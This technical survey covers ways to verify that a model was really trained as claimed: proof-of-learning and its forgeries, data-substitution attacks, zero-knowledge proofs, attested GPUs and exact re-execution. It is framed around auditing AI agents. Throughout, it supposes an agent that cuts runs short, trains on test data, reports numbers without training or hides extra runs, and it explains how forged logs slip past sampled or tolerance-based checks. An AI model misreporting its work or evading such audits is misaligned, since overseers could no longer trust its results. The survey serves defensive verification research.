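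Retraining is unlikely to reproduce a stolen network's weights. Fang and colleagues found that the weights of a trained ResNet-20, taken as a single vector, have a length of about 55. The vectors of independently trained ResNet-20 models end up about 71 apart, so the angle between them is roughly 80 degrees and they are nearly unrelated. A thief would have to steer training toward the stolen weights using only steps that look ordinary to the verifier.

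Fang and colleagues tried several ways of steering and none succeeded:

- They looked for a helpful order of the training examples. In the histograms they show, no single example produced an update that brought the new model closer to the stolen one, either at the start or after 200 epochs.
- They created artificial training data. The goal of training normally and the goal of approaching the stolen weights often worked against each other.
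- They gave the thief control over the optimizer, which the scheme does not allow. The distance then fell steadily, but it was still far from zero after as much computation as honest training.

A thief could also wait for a lucky honest run that happened to be cheap. Fang and colleagues derived a lower limit on the number of attempts this takes. Let E be the average cost of an honest log ending at the stolen weights, V the variance of that cost, and c the fraction of the average that the thief is willing to pay. The chance that one such log is cheap enough is at most

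P = V / ((1 − c)² × E²)

For a two-thirds chance of success, the thief needs at least log(1/3) / log(1 − P) attempts, where P is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the computation per attempt has a standard deviation of 5% of the average and the thief wants to use half the average, P is 0.01 and the thief needs at least 109 attempts. Together, those attempts would take far more computation than one honest run. The formula does not rule out a cleverer method that uses the stolen weights directly.

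A proof that forging a log takes at least as much computation as training would have to rule out every shortcut, and that depends on unsolved problems in learning theory. The error of a deep network has many low points, and training can reach each of them along many paths. Nobody knows whether a forger who already knows one low point can find a valid path to it more easily. Fang and colleagues compare this to transferring knowledge between models. Existing transfer methods copy a model's behavior, whereas a forger has to reproduce its exact weights.

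The other two assumptions involve similar gaps in knowledge. Setting the best tolerance would require a theory of how noise affects training, and choosing a representative group would require knowing which updates the final weights depend on. Fang and colleagues conclude that the scheme cannot currently be formally proved secure, and recommend greater use of cryptographic commitments.

For an audit of agent-run experiments, the assumption about how much compute a forgery takes is usually less important than the other two. An agent that cuts run 137 short can report whatever weights the shorter run produced, so it doesn't need to match anyone else's. The compute assumption matters if the agent downloaded a finished model and presents it as its own work.

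### One model, two possible datasets

A log can also pair real checkpoints with a false list of training data, a deliberate substitution that researchers call data forging. An agent might do this to hide that it trained on test examples, and a company might do it to hide its use of private or copyrighted material. The verifier needs to know whether two different batches can produce the same update.

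Thudi and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 in a paper on machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. Suliman and colleagues report that Thudi's group proved that, for any tolerance above zero, the chance of finding a substitute approaches certainty as batches grow without limit, if both datasets come from the same source. This is because a gradient is an average over the batch, and averages over very large samples from one source are nearly equal. Real batches are finite, so the proof does not show how close a substitute can get in practice.

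*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) applied the idea to membership inference, which tries to establish whether a model's training data included a particular example. A company could answer a positive result with a log in which the example never appears. The paper reported producing valid logs of this kind for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

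Those percentages do not measure how often a careful verifier would accept the log. Kong and colleagues retrained models from the substituted batches and checked whether the new weights were close to the original ones and whether five membership tests gave the same answers for both models. They left the verifier to choose a tolerance that allows for hardware differences. They also found that unusual examples may have no suitable substitute, and they proved that, for a simple linear model trained on one example at a time, the method fails if the example to be replaced lies outside the space that all the others occupy.

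In 2023, Baluta and colleagues argued, as Suliman and colleagues report, that a verifier with the original seeds, software and hardware should accept no error, because the computation is deterministic. Baluta's group proved that existing forgery methods cannot produce a substitute with exactly zero error. A verifier with the same setup can therefore detect the substitution easily, but verifiers often lack the original hardware.

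Suliman and colleagues settled much of the disagreement by measuring both kinds of error. They trained four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, saved a checkpoint after every step, and recomputed each step ten times. They then ran the substitution methods on the same logs. The table compares the largest l2 distance they found in honest repeats with the errors from substituted batches.

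| Number format used in training | Largest honest error after one step | Error if all examples in the batch are substitutes | Error if one example is a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 0.000001 | at least 10,000 times larger | from about 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| 16-bit (float16) | 0.00007 | at least 10,000 times larger | varies widely during training |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.0006 | about 100 times larger | similar or about 10 times larger, at the closest |

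The substitution methods therefore failed against a verifier who knew the usual size of numerical errors in honest training. They came closest with bfloat16, a format that keeps fewer digits and produces more noise, and when they replaced only one example in a batch of 100. An example that the model already handles well contributes little to the gradient, so replacing it has little effect. Early in training, most examples contribute a lot, and good substitutes are harder to find. Since a training example normally appears once per epoch, the forger has to find good substitutes early in training as well as later.

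The result depends on a tight tolerance, which is difficult to set. When Suliman and colleagues recomputed the steps of a network called LeNet on the same type of GPU, the errors were about 0.00000001. Between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100, they were ten times larger. With deterministic settings, the errors fell to zero on the same type of GPU but rose to about 0.000001 between types. A verifier who set the tolerance from tests on one type of GPU could reject a genuine log from another.

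Tolerances also do not carry over from one study to the next. Jia and colleagues' one-step error for ResNet-20 was 0.001 on the normalized scale, or an l2 distance of about 0.07. That is tens of thousands of times larger than any 32-bit error Suliman and colleagues measured with their own networks and software. A verifier therefore has to measure the errors that arise in honest training for each combination of model, settings and hardware.

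A verifier who recomputes only a sample of steps can also miss a forgery. Suppose an agent trained run 137 on one test image and removed it from the log. The image would appear in about 26 of the 10,000 steps, once per epoch, and a verifier who recomputed 44 random steps would miss all of them about 89% of the time. With segments of 100 steps, the image would affect about 26 of the 100 segments, and 20 random checks would almost certainly include at least one. But the verifier would then have to distinguish the effect of one image from the noise of 100 steps. Suliman and colleagues note that a verifier has to recompute every step to establish that a model never used a particular example.

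Future methods might find substitute training data that matches the original gradients more closely. Suliman and colleagues proved that when a fully connected network trains on one example at a time, two different examples with ordinary labels never give the same gradient. With larger batches, infinitely many substitutes can exist if the network's first layer is small enough. The researchers constructed some with errors of about 0.0000001, which is within the range of hardware noise.

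However, these substitutes were not guaranteed to be valid images, since their pixel values could fall outside the permitted range. The authors know of no efficient way to find substitutes within that range and suspect that doing so is computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it. A verifier should therefore check that the training data are valid inputs, in addition to checking their hashes. The verifier could also supply the random seed for the batch order after the prover commits to the dataset and before training starts, so that the prover cannot choose which examples to list for each step.

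### Testing whether the checkpoints contain traces of the data

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to cover whole classes of attack at once, whereas each repair described so far responds to a particular attack. They consider a dispute in which several parties claim to have trained the same model and a court or patent office must choose between them.

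They classify forged logs in two ways. One is whether the forger produces the checkpoints by running the training program named in the log, or invents the checkpoints first and looks for an explanation afterward. The other is whether the false part is the training program or the data. The classification gives a verifier three main cases to look for:

- The program trains on real data but secretly steers toward the known final weights.
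- The program has almost no effect on the weights, so any data would seem to fit. The logs that defeated the fixed tolerance belong here.
- No suitable data exist that would lead from one checkpoint to the next. This matters most when privacy rules prevent the verifier from seeing the data.

Chang and colleagues leave out logs with missing parts or a false starting point, which existing checks can find. They also assume that no forger can reach the final weights with less computation than the honest trainer, unless the forger's program already contains those weights. This is nearly the same as assuming that forging a log takes at least as much computation as training, so their security argument depends on a claim that remains unproved.

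Under these assumptions, Chang and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the data and the checkpoints is higher in an honest log than in a log from a manipulated program. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In honest training, the data determine each update apart from a little noise, so the checkpoints contain a good deal of information about the data. If the forger manipulates the program, the final weights largely determine the path and the data matter less. If the forger uses false data instead, any examples that fit the checkpoints will look unlike the real ones.

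Nobody can measure mutual information accurately for checkpoints with hundreds of thousands of weights, so the verifier uses an indirect test:

1. Create a small set of artificial images and adjust them until training on them follows the recorded checkpoints as closely as possible.
2. Train several new models on these images.
3. Measure the new models' accuracy on real test images.
4. Accept the log whose artificial images lead to the highest accuracy.

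For example, if the checkpoints came from training on real pictures of cats and trucks, the artificial images should contain some of the features that distinguish cats from trucks. The verifier never sees the original training data.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three networks, comparing each honest log with seven forged ones made by four methods. The table shows the accuracy from the honest log divided by the accuracy from the most successful forged log. A value below 1 means the verifier would choose a forgery. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

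| Dataset and network | 10 artificial images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| CIFAR-100, small network | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

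The verifier chose the honest log every time with the largest set of artificial images, but often chose a forged one when there were too few images. The closest successful result was 1.07, a 7% margin in an average over only three new models. The paper also gives inconsistent values for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the largest set, 1.30 in one table and 1.16 in another, though both favor the honest log.

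The hardest forgery to detect was usually the one that trained on real data while steering toward the final weights. Forgeries that ignored the data were usually much easier to detect, with ratios as high as 10.8. The margins tended to grow with larger networks and the more complex dataset. This is encouraging for commercial models, but all the tests used small images. Chang and colleagues note that most methods for creating such artificial data are designed for images, and that the size of large language models could make the method very computationally intensive.

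Chang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that avoids access to the data, proposed by Yunpeng Liu and colleagues in 2023, which checks six statistical properties of the checkpoints. They saved checkpoints five epochs apart and found that five of the properties had the same values for an honest log and a forged one. The sixth, the largest distance between neighboring checkpoints, should have been smaller for the honest log, but it was 0.021 for the honest log and 0.019 for the forged one.

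The new method chooses the best of several competing logs, and would choose one even if all of them were false. An agent that reports 200 experiments normally supplies only one log for each, so the verifier has no competing honest log to compare it with. The verifier could train reference models to learn what score an honest log should get, but that would use some of the computation the check is meant to save. A high score would also not show how long a run was, because even 2,000 genuine steps on real data leave traces of that data.

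## 2023 to 2026: cryptographic proofs of training and attested hardware

Most of the checks described so far require the verifier to do some training of its own. The verifier can avoid this if the prover either attaches a cryptographic proof that every training step is correct or trains on protected hardware that signs a statement about which program it ran.

### What a proof of training states

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defines a proof that a stated training algorithm, applied to a particular dataset, produces a particular model. The prover first publishes commitments to the dataset and the model. The verifier receives these commitments, the proof and the training settings, such as the architecture, learning rate and number of steps.

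The proof is zero-knowledge, so the verifier learns nothing about the data or the weights beyond the claim being proved. A company could show a regulator how it trained a model without handing over either.

A proof of training covers every step, including a single false one among 10,000 that a spot-check could easily miss. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove that their verifier has only a negligible chance of accepting a run with even one wrong calculation. They also point out that proof-of-learning does not stop someone willing to use extra computation to plant a backdoor.

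### One update as a set of equations

These proof systems work by adding and multiplying whole numbers, so the prover has to express each training step as equations between whole numbers.

A model might have a single weight, w, and predict w × x. If the correct answer is y and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (w × x − y) × x. With w = 0.5, x = 2 and y = 0.9, the prediction is 1.0, the error is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.48.

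To avoid decimals, the prover multiplies every number by 100. The product of two such numbers is then 100 times too large, so the prover divides it by 100 and records the remainder, r. The update becomes five equations:

| Calculation | Equation | With the numbers filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, Z | W × X = 100 × Z + r₁ | 50 × 200 = 100 × 100 + 0 |
| Error, E | E = Z − Y | 10 = 100 − 90 |
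| Gradient, G | E × X = 100 × G + r₂ | 10 × 200 = 100 × 20 + 0 |
| Change in weight, U | 10 × G = 100 × U + r₃ | 10 × 20 = 100 × 2 + 0 |
| New weight | W_new = W − U | 48 = 50 − 2 |

Each remainder must be between 0 and 99. A prover who wants to claim a new weight of 47 needs U to be 3, but the fourth equation then requires a remainder of −100. Changing G to fix this would break the third equation.

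A real network has the same kinds of equations, with matrices instead of single numbers. It also contains operations that are not sums or products, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For each ReLU input z, Sun and colleagues have the prover supply its absolute value, a, and a bit, s, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. The proof must then show that z = a × (2s − 1) and that the output is a × s. For example, if z is −3, a is 3 and s is 0, so the first equation gives −3 and the output is 0.

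Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result in any order, so the verifier doesn't need to allow for small numerical differences. But the proof covers only training done in this arithmetic. If an agent trained run 137 with ordinary floating-point software, it would have to retrain the model in whole-number arithmetic to get a proof, and would probably end up with slightly different weights.

### Checking the equations and joining the steps

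The verifier saves work by testing the equations at random points. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, A and B, gives C. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. With Freivalds' algorithm, the verifier picks a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes three million multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ.

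Sun and colleagues use a related method called the sumcheck protocol. It reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about one random point, which the verifier can check against the prover's commitments without seeing the matrices. The proof must also show that each step starts from the weights the previous step ended with.

Sun and colleagues combine training steps by stacking the same operation from many steps into one large table and proving it all at once. They can do this because the prover has already committed to the intermediate values, so the proof does not have to follow the order of training. Combining 1,024 steps reduced the proving time from 6.2 to 0.86 seconds per step.

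*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that builds proofs recursively. Each new proof covers one more training step and also shows that the previous proof was valid. The latest proof therefore covers the whole run so far, and its size does not depend on the length of the run.

### What these proofs cost

In 2023, Garg and colleagues combined two families of methods to produce proofs of training for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input feature. The first, zk-SNARKs, gives very short proofs, but they take at least 1,000 times as long to produce as the training itself. The second, MPC-in-the-head, gives proofs that are quick to produce but about as large as the whole computation. The researchers used MPC-in-the-head for operations such as rounding.

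The dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Generating the proof took about 70 minutes, not counting an untimed preparatory phase, while ordinary training took about one second. Verification took 26.5 seconds, so anyone allowed to see the data could have repeated the training much faster than they could check the proof.

Sun and colleagues generated cryptographic proofs of training steps for a network with 10 million weights on one A100 GPU. Verification took 0.19 seconds per step, which they attribute to a checking procedure that uses the GPU inefficiently. Each training step involves roughly four billion arithmetic operations, which should take the same GPU a few milliseconds at most, so recomputing the step would again be faster than checking the proof.

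Abbaszadeh and colleagues made verification much cheaper but proving much slower. The table compares the three systems.

| Model | Prover time | Proof size | Verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 70 minutes for the whole run | under 350 MB | 26.5 seconds for the whole run |
| Fully connected network, 10 million weights (zkDL) | 0.86 seconds per step | about 9 kB per step, mostly commitments | 0.19 seconds per step |
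| VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights (Kaizen) | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB for the whole run | 0.1 seconds for the whole run |

The two larger networks have different structures and batch sizes (64 for zkDL and 16 for Kaizen), so the table does not show which method is better in general. It does give an idea of how long it would take to produce and check a proof for run 137, which has 10,000 steps. At zkDL's rates, the agent would need about 2.4 hours to produce the proof and the verifier would need 32 minutes to check it. With Kaizen, the agent would need five months and the verifier a tenth of a second.

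This overhead may be justified when the data or the weights are secret. An auditor of an agent's experiments can usually see both, so re-running the computation is the better choice for small models.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradients, for a language model. *zkLLMPoT* instead has the developer prove a claim about the result of training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's error on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking took less than half a second.

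These times are for the separate operations. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers. A similar proof could confirm run 137's accuracy of 91.2% without revealing the model.

### A 2026 proposal for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They cite a 2025 estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. They accept that figure for existing methods but argue that a different design could reduce the developer's overhead to between 2 and 10%.

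The design has four parts:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed specification of a training step.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. The developer publishes these hashes as further commitments, linked in a chain.
3. A device belonging to the auditor hashes the traffic between the machines. Without this independent record, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never happened.
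4. Once the chain is fixed, the auditor reveals a random choice of steps and values. The developer recomputes those steps and proves that the chosen values follow from the committed inputs.

The proof would cover the floating-point arithmetic the GPU performed. It would split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and check the rounding of every multiplication and addition it covers. Each multiplication and the addition that follows it would take about 90 constraints, the basic equations of the proof system.

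Freivalds' algorithm does not work for this arithmetic, because A(Br) and Cr round differently even when C is correct. Checking every multiplication in a single step of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 170 years on 1,024 GPUs at the speed the proposal assumes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore check 4,605 random entries of each large matrix. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10^−20. With sampling, checking a full step would take an estimated seven hours and cost $14,000.

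The design is therefore a spot-check in which the verifier relies on a proof instead of recomputing the steps. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing them all is about 0.004%. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the auditor has about a 1% chance of finding one.

The cost depends heavily on how thorough the auditor is. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs for a $100 million training run would cost $326,000. This pays for only ten full-step proofs, plus about 10,600 cheaper checks, most of which cover a single operation. A thousand full-step proofs would cost $14 million.

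Little of this system exists yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested some of the hashing and communication software and measured the overhead of making training deterministic, which was 1.6 to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. They calculated the proving times from assumed speeds that they say may be too optimistic. They expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems.

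The riskiest of these is the proof of the backward pass. Nobody has produced one for a complete language model in floating-point arithmetic, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol if such a proof were impossible. According to them, existing systems have so far proved only single steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Proving one step takes about 250 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights.

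Hardware faults are another difficulty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect an honest run of this size to contain between 100 and 1,000 undetected calculation errors, and the auditor would need a way to distinguish these from cheating.

Liang and colleagues think such proofs are too slow and doubt that anyone can prove every backward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to prove only samples, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Whether sampling will work is uncertain until someone builds the proposal's central component.

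The design also works poorly for small experiments. If run 137 fits on one machine, the auditor's device has no traffic between machines to record.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it, and detects attempts to change it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software inside.

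Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a typical arrangement. An Intel processor signs a measurement, which is a hash of the software that it loaded at launch. The NVIDIA GPU signs a separate report about its own state. A remote verifier would normally make four checks:

1. Follow the certificates from each signing key back to Intel or NVIDIA.
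2. Compare the measurement with the hash of the software that the verifier approved.
3. Confirm from the GPU's report that its protected mode is on.
4. Look for a random number that the verifier sent beforehand, so that the prover cannot reuse an old statement.

The measurement covers only what the processor loaded at launch, which is a serious limitation for AI agents. If the approved software is an ordinary operating system in which the agent writes and runs its own scripts, the signed statement will be the same whether the agent trains a model or prints "91.2%" without training anything.

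To support a claim about run 137, the approved software has to include a recording program that the agent cannot alter. This program hashes the script, the data and the output and adds the hashes to a signed statement. *Training Witnesses* also relies on a sealed program to sign its records. Morrison (2025) said in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk for the company EQTYLab, that conventional attestation proves that a computation was confidential and what environment it ran in. EQTYLab's product adds records of the data and code, with an overhead Morrison put at 10%.

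Protected hardware adds far less computing time than a cryptographic proof. Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs on eight B200 GPUs with and without protection. With protection, a model with 41 billion weights took 13% longer to train in a 16-bit number format and 24% longer in an 8-bit format. All the extra time came from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Answering queries on a well-configured system was only 1 to 3% slower.

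Small experiments may have a different overhead, because each operation the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 extra microseconds. If each step of run 137 sends 200 operations, the delay adds up to 24 seconds, or about 7% of a six-minute run. For a tiny network whose steps take a millisecond or two, the same delay could more than double the running time. Programmers can avoid most of it by bundling many operations together. Protected mode also makes the GPU's usual timers unreliable, so an agent looking for faster training methods has to measure speed another way.

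### Whom the verifier has to trust

A verifier who relies on attestation has to trust Intel and NVIDIA to protect their signing keys and write firmware that measures software correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a weakness for international agreements, because countries may not want to depend on a few companies' chips. They estimate that new hardware designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

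Protection also depends on the hardware generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 leaves the GPU's memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, while the newer B100 encrypts both. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that even on the later B300, a customer who rents several GPUs cannot yet verify the host software that manages the connections between them.

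Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on trusted execution environments. Someone who can open a machine and attach equipment to it may be able to read protected data or extract a signing key. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a statement about a program that never ran, and the statement will pass all four checks until the manufacturer revokes the key. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and did not test whether the protection works.

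An agent that works over a network cannot carry out a physical attack, but the owner of the machine can. Attestation therefore protects better against a dishonest agent than against a dishonest laboratory that owns its hardware. A laboratory's statements are more convincing if the machine is in a data center run by someone with no interest in the result.

### Valid proofs of the wrong experiment

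Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware can both show that a particular program turned particular inputs into a particular output, but they do not show that it was the right program. If a training script mistakenly adds test examples to the training set, the prover can still produce a valid proof, and the hardware will still sign an attestation of the run.

The verifier therefore has to read the code and inspect the data, or get further evidence about them. Garg and colleagues suggest asking the prover for additional proofs about the committed dataset, such as a proof that it contains certain examples. A proof that the training set contains no test examples would rule out exact copies, but not slightly altered ones.

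The agent can also attach a valid proof to the wrong claim, so the verifier has to check each number in the agent's report against the output that the proof or signed statement covers.

Proofs for 200 runs do not show whether the agent carried out 60 more. A recording program on protected hardware could number every run and include the count in its signed statements. The verifier would then notice any missing runs, unless the agent did them on a different machine.

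## 2024 to 2026: exact re-execution and the settling of disputes

If every honest repeat of a training run gave exactly the same weights, the verifier would not need to allow for numerical differences. It could compare hashes and reject a segment over a single wrong digit. Forgers could not hide false steps within a tolerance, as they did in the logs that defeated the first proof-of-learning scheme. The prover could also send a 32-byte hash of a segment's final checkpoint instead of the checkpoint itself.

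The usual deterministic settings are not enough for exact re-execution when the prover and the verifier have different machines. PyTorch, a widely used training library, guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. Researchers have mainly tried either having the verifier copy the prover's rounding or having both use software that gives the same sums on any supported machine.

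### Copying the prover's rounding

Adding numbers in a different order first changes the last digits of the result. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh therefore train with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences.

Rounding does not remove every difference, because two nearly equal values can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to two decimals. The trainer's GPU gives 0.48501, which rounds to 0.49, and the auditor's gives 0.48499, which rounds to 0.48. The trainer records "up" in a rounding log, which the auditor uses to change 0.48 to 0.49.

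The auditor cannot copy every rounding decision the trainer made. If the trainer has 0.48001 and the auditor has 0.47999, both values round to 0.48. But the trainer rounded down, and an auditor that also rounded down would get 0.47. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records "ignore" whenever its value was already close to the rounded one.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), and every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights. They had to change how the software draws random numbers, because the same seed gave the same list on different GPUs only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers.

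The main drawback is the storage required. After compression, the rounding log takes 91 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 18 for GPT-2, or 910 and 180 gigabytes over 10,000 steps. The auditor needs fewer than one in ten million of the recorded decisions, but the trainer cannot tell in advance which ones. The paper reports that proof-of-learning would need 140 times as much storage for GPT-2 if it saved a checkpoint after every step. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the default in the original code, proof-of-learning would need about 28 megabytes per step, so the rounding log's advantage is small.

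A dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's GPU type could also falsify some rounding decisions. The paper argues that this gives little control to the trainer, who can choose only among models that differ in a few roundings. Models trained on different GPU types were about 1.1 apart in l2 distance, compared with 133 for models trained on the data in different orders. The researchers leave a full analysis of this manipulation to future work.

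### Fixing the order of addition

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes every GPU add numbers in the same order by replacing the standard operations used in training with a library called RepOps. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum, so RepOps lets the GPU work on many entries at once but adds the terms within each entry one after another.

The table shows how much longer training took with the two methods. The RepOps figures compare it with PyTorch at the same 32-bit precision.

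| Method | Model and task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log | ResNet-50, full training | A40, Titan XP or RTX 2080 Ti | 17% for the trainer, 29% for the auditor |
| Rounding log | GPT-2, fine-tuning | A40, Titan XP or RTX 2080 Ti | 38% for the trainer, 69% for the auditor |
| RepOps | DistilBERT (66 million weights), training | T4 | 258% |
| RepOps | DistilBERT, training | A100 | 312% |
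| RepOps | Llama-1B (1 billion weights), training | T4 | 374% |
| RepOps | Llama-1B, training | A100 | 67% |
| RepOps | Llama-8B (8 billion weights), LoRA fine-tuning | A100 | 126% |

The rounding log probably adds more overhead than it appears to. Its ResNet-50 baseline takes 24 seconds for a single step on 64 small images, which is so slow that it probably already includes the 64-bit arithmetic. If so, the overhead compared with ordinary 32-bit training would be much larger.

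RepOps slows small models more than large ones on the A100, because small matrices have too few entries to keep a powerful GPU busy. This is a disadvantage for auditing AI agents, which often run small experiments. At 312% overhead, a six-minute run would take almost 25 minutes.

The 2025 version of RepOps worked only on single NVIDIA GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues extended it to clusters, ordinary processors and Apple GPUs for their auditable language model. This required more than fixing the order of addition. Some chips round once when they compute a × b + c and others round twice, so the software forces all of them to round twice. Apple GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so the other devices have to do the same. The slowdown was roughly fivefold on the full cluster and 6.8-fold on a single machine with eight GPUs. Hashing the model's full state added about six seconds to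 each step, which otherwise took about 22 seconds on the full cluster.

A newer method makes the order of addition irrelevant. Order matters only if the machine rounds partway through a sum. If it keeps four digits instead of three, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.008 in any order. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to training with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that GPUs can compute most of the sums in matrix multiplications without rounding. The software tests whether each sum was free of rounding and, if not, recomputes it exactly.

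Rhyner's team trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps and got identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. On the AMD GPUs, the method made 4-bit training 12 to 61% slower for larger inputs and up to 77% slower for smaller ones. This slowdown is much smaller than that of the extended RepOps, but the method applies only to 4-bit training.

All these methods require the prover to change its training software before the run starts, so an auditor cannot apply them to a run that an agent has already done with ordinary software. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a possible alternative that reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor and only requires the prover to name the GPU type. The method worked in every test on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, but a training step also contains other operations, and ordinary processors are much slower than GPUs.

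### Settling a disagreement between two providers

Exact results also let someone with little computing power settle a dispute about a long run. In refereed delegation, a client gives the same job to two or more compute providers. If their results differ, a referee, who can be the client, finds out which one is wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described the method for ordinary programs in 2013, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to machine learning.

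Suppose providers A and B both carry out run 137, which has 10,000 steps, and B alters one gradient at step 6,200. They start from the same weights, but the hashes of their final weights differ. The referee asks both for the hash at step 5,000. The hashes match, so the referee looks in the second half of the run. The hashes at step 7,500 differ, so the runs must have diverged between steps 5,000 and 7,500.

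Each question halves the range. The next three concern steps 6,250, 5,625 and 5,937. The fourteenth concerns step 6,199, where the hashes match. The referee already knows that the hashes differ at step 6,200, so that is the disputed step. Fourteen questions are always enough for a run of this length, because 14 halvings can narrow a range of up to 16,384 steps to one.

The referee could now repeat step 6,200, but for a large model even one step may need more memory than the referee has. A step consists of many smaller operations, such as matrix multiplications. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of each one, and the referee looks for the first operation on which they disagree. If there are 1,000 operations, this takes at most ten more halvings. There are three possibilities:

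- The providers name different operations. The referee checks which one belongs to the model the client specified.
- They report different inputs. The referee traces these back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which both agreed.
- They report the same inputs but different outputs. The referee repeats this one operation.

In the example, A and B agree on the inputs to an operation in the backward pass but report different gradients. The referee repeats the operation and rejects B's result. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

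In the Verde protocol, the referee requests many hashes at once instead of halving the disputed range each round. Hashing the state of Llama-8B takes about 15 seconds, so hashing after every step would be slow. With 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, the referee finds the disputed segment of run 137 in one round. The providers then repeat only the 100 steps in that segment, or 1% of the run, and hash the state after each step.

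### What the second execution costs

The referee always accepts the correct result if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. But if all the providers return the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they return different false results, the referee accepts one of them.

At least two providers have to do the whole job, so the total computation is the same as for full re-execution, but the verifier no longer needs the hardware to do the work. With the overhead that RepOps adds, training Llama-1B twice on A100 GPUs would take about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run. That is far below the factor of at least 10,000 that Arun and colleagues give for cryptographic proofs.

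When one provider is an AI agent, the other can be a simple program that runs the agent's committed script on another machine and has no opportunity to invent a result. A second copy of the same agent would be riskier, because both copies might take the same shortcut. Arun and colleagues also warn that providers may share faults because they use the same data center.

### Accepting results unless an audit fails

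Repeating every run is wasteful if most provers are honest. With optimistic checking, the client accepts a result by default, and someone repeats the work only after a challenge or in a random audit. *EigenAI* (2026) applies this method to AI models' answers. Its software gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so a challenger can settle a dispute by repeating the run and comparing the outputs byte by byte. A dishonest operator loses money.

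Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, do use a tolerance, because they consider exact repetition difficult to combine with optimized training software. They designed their system for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model:

1. The client publishes the starting model, the data, the settings and the random seeds, along with a tolerance measured in honest training on several GPU types.
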